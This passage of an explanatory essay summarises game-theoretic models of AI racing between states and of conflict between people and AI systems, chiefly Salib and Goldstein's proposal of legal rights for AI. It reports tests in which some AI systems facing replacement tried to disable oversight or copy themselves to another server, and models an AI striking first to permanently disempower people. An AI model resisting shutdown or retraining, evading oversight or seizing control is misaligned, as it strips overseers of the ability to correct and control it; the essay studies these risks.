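| 68% | None | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold in each row. Between the two thresholds they are in a stag hunt, and each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. If a government thought losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, it would pause in all three cases, even if its rival raced.

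Unequal states may disagree about whether to race or pause. Suppose the leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning if both raced, the winner takes everything, and disaster means a loss of 3. The leader then does slightly better by pausing, and the other state by racing. But pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to about 47 per cent. In the model the leader cannot prevent this, but a real government might sabotage the state that was catching up. A moratorium could therefore reduce the danger of an unsafe system and still leave a motive for preventive attack.

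Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. But policy has not moved steadily in that direction. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

### People and AI systems that might attack each other

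An AI system could itself be one of the parties that fear a first strike. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile system only before it became superintelligent. If the system anticipated this, each side might have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. They concentrate on systems that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of winning. In the model, people attack by shutting a system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and a system attacks by permanently depriving people of the power to stop it. Each side has a reason to make its attack final, because a weakened opponent could recover and strike back.

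Present law makes this conflict more likely, in Salib and Goldstein's view. A company owns its AI systems and may delete any that do not serve its purposes, and the state will back it up. A system with other goals therefore has a reason to resist. In earlier tests, some AI systems that expected their developers to replace them tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server. Salib and Goldstein give the game these values:

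| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People hold back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that offence has the advantage. They accept that the real game might be a stag hunt, but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a stag hunt instead, in which a system that gains more from cooperation than from confrontation will cooperate as long as people trust it.

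Threats of punishment would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because the system already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might not help either. In the table, people could give up enough of their gains to make obedience worthwhile for the system. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than they gained by keeping the system under control. People might also withdraw the right later, especially if they expected the system to grow stronger and wanted to act before it did.

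Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side and attacking is worth 5,000, then 1,667 bargains are worth more to either side than attacking. Salib and Goldstein compare this with trade between countries, which about twice as many studies link to peace as find the opposite.

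Trade on these terms would change the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack would still be possible. If the two sides expected 1,667 more bargains, either would do better to strike first if it saw even a 0.1 per cent chance that the other would attack. If future trade were worth 10,000 to each, that chance would have to reach 83 per cent before striking first was the better choice. The rights would work much better if both sides expected a long and profitable relationship.

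The total also assumes that future bargains are worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would only increase the number of bargains needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each bargain had a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth 3,000 on average, which is still less than the value of attacking.

Trade restrains an AI system only while it needs willing partners. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last long after AI surpasses people at every task, because a system's time might be too valuable to spend on work that people could do for it. But a system that could defeat humanity at little risk might take what it wanted instead of trading. They leave systems that powerful out of their model.
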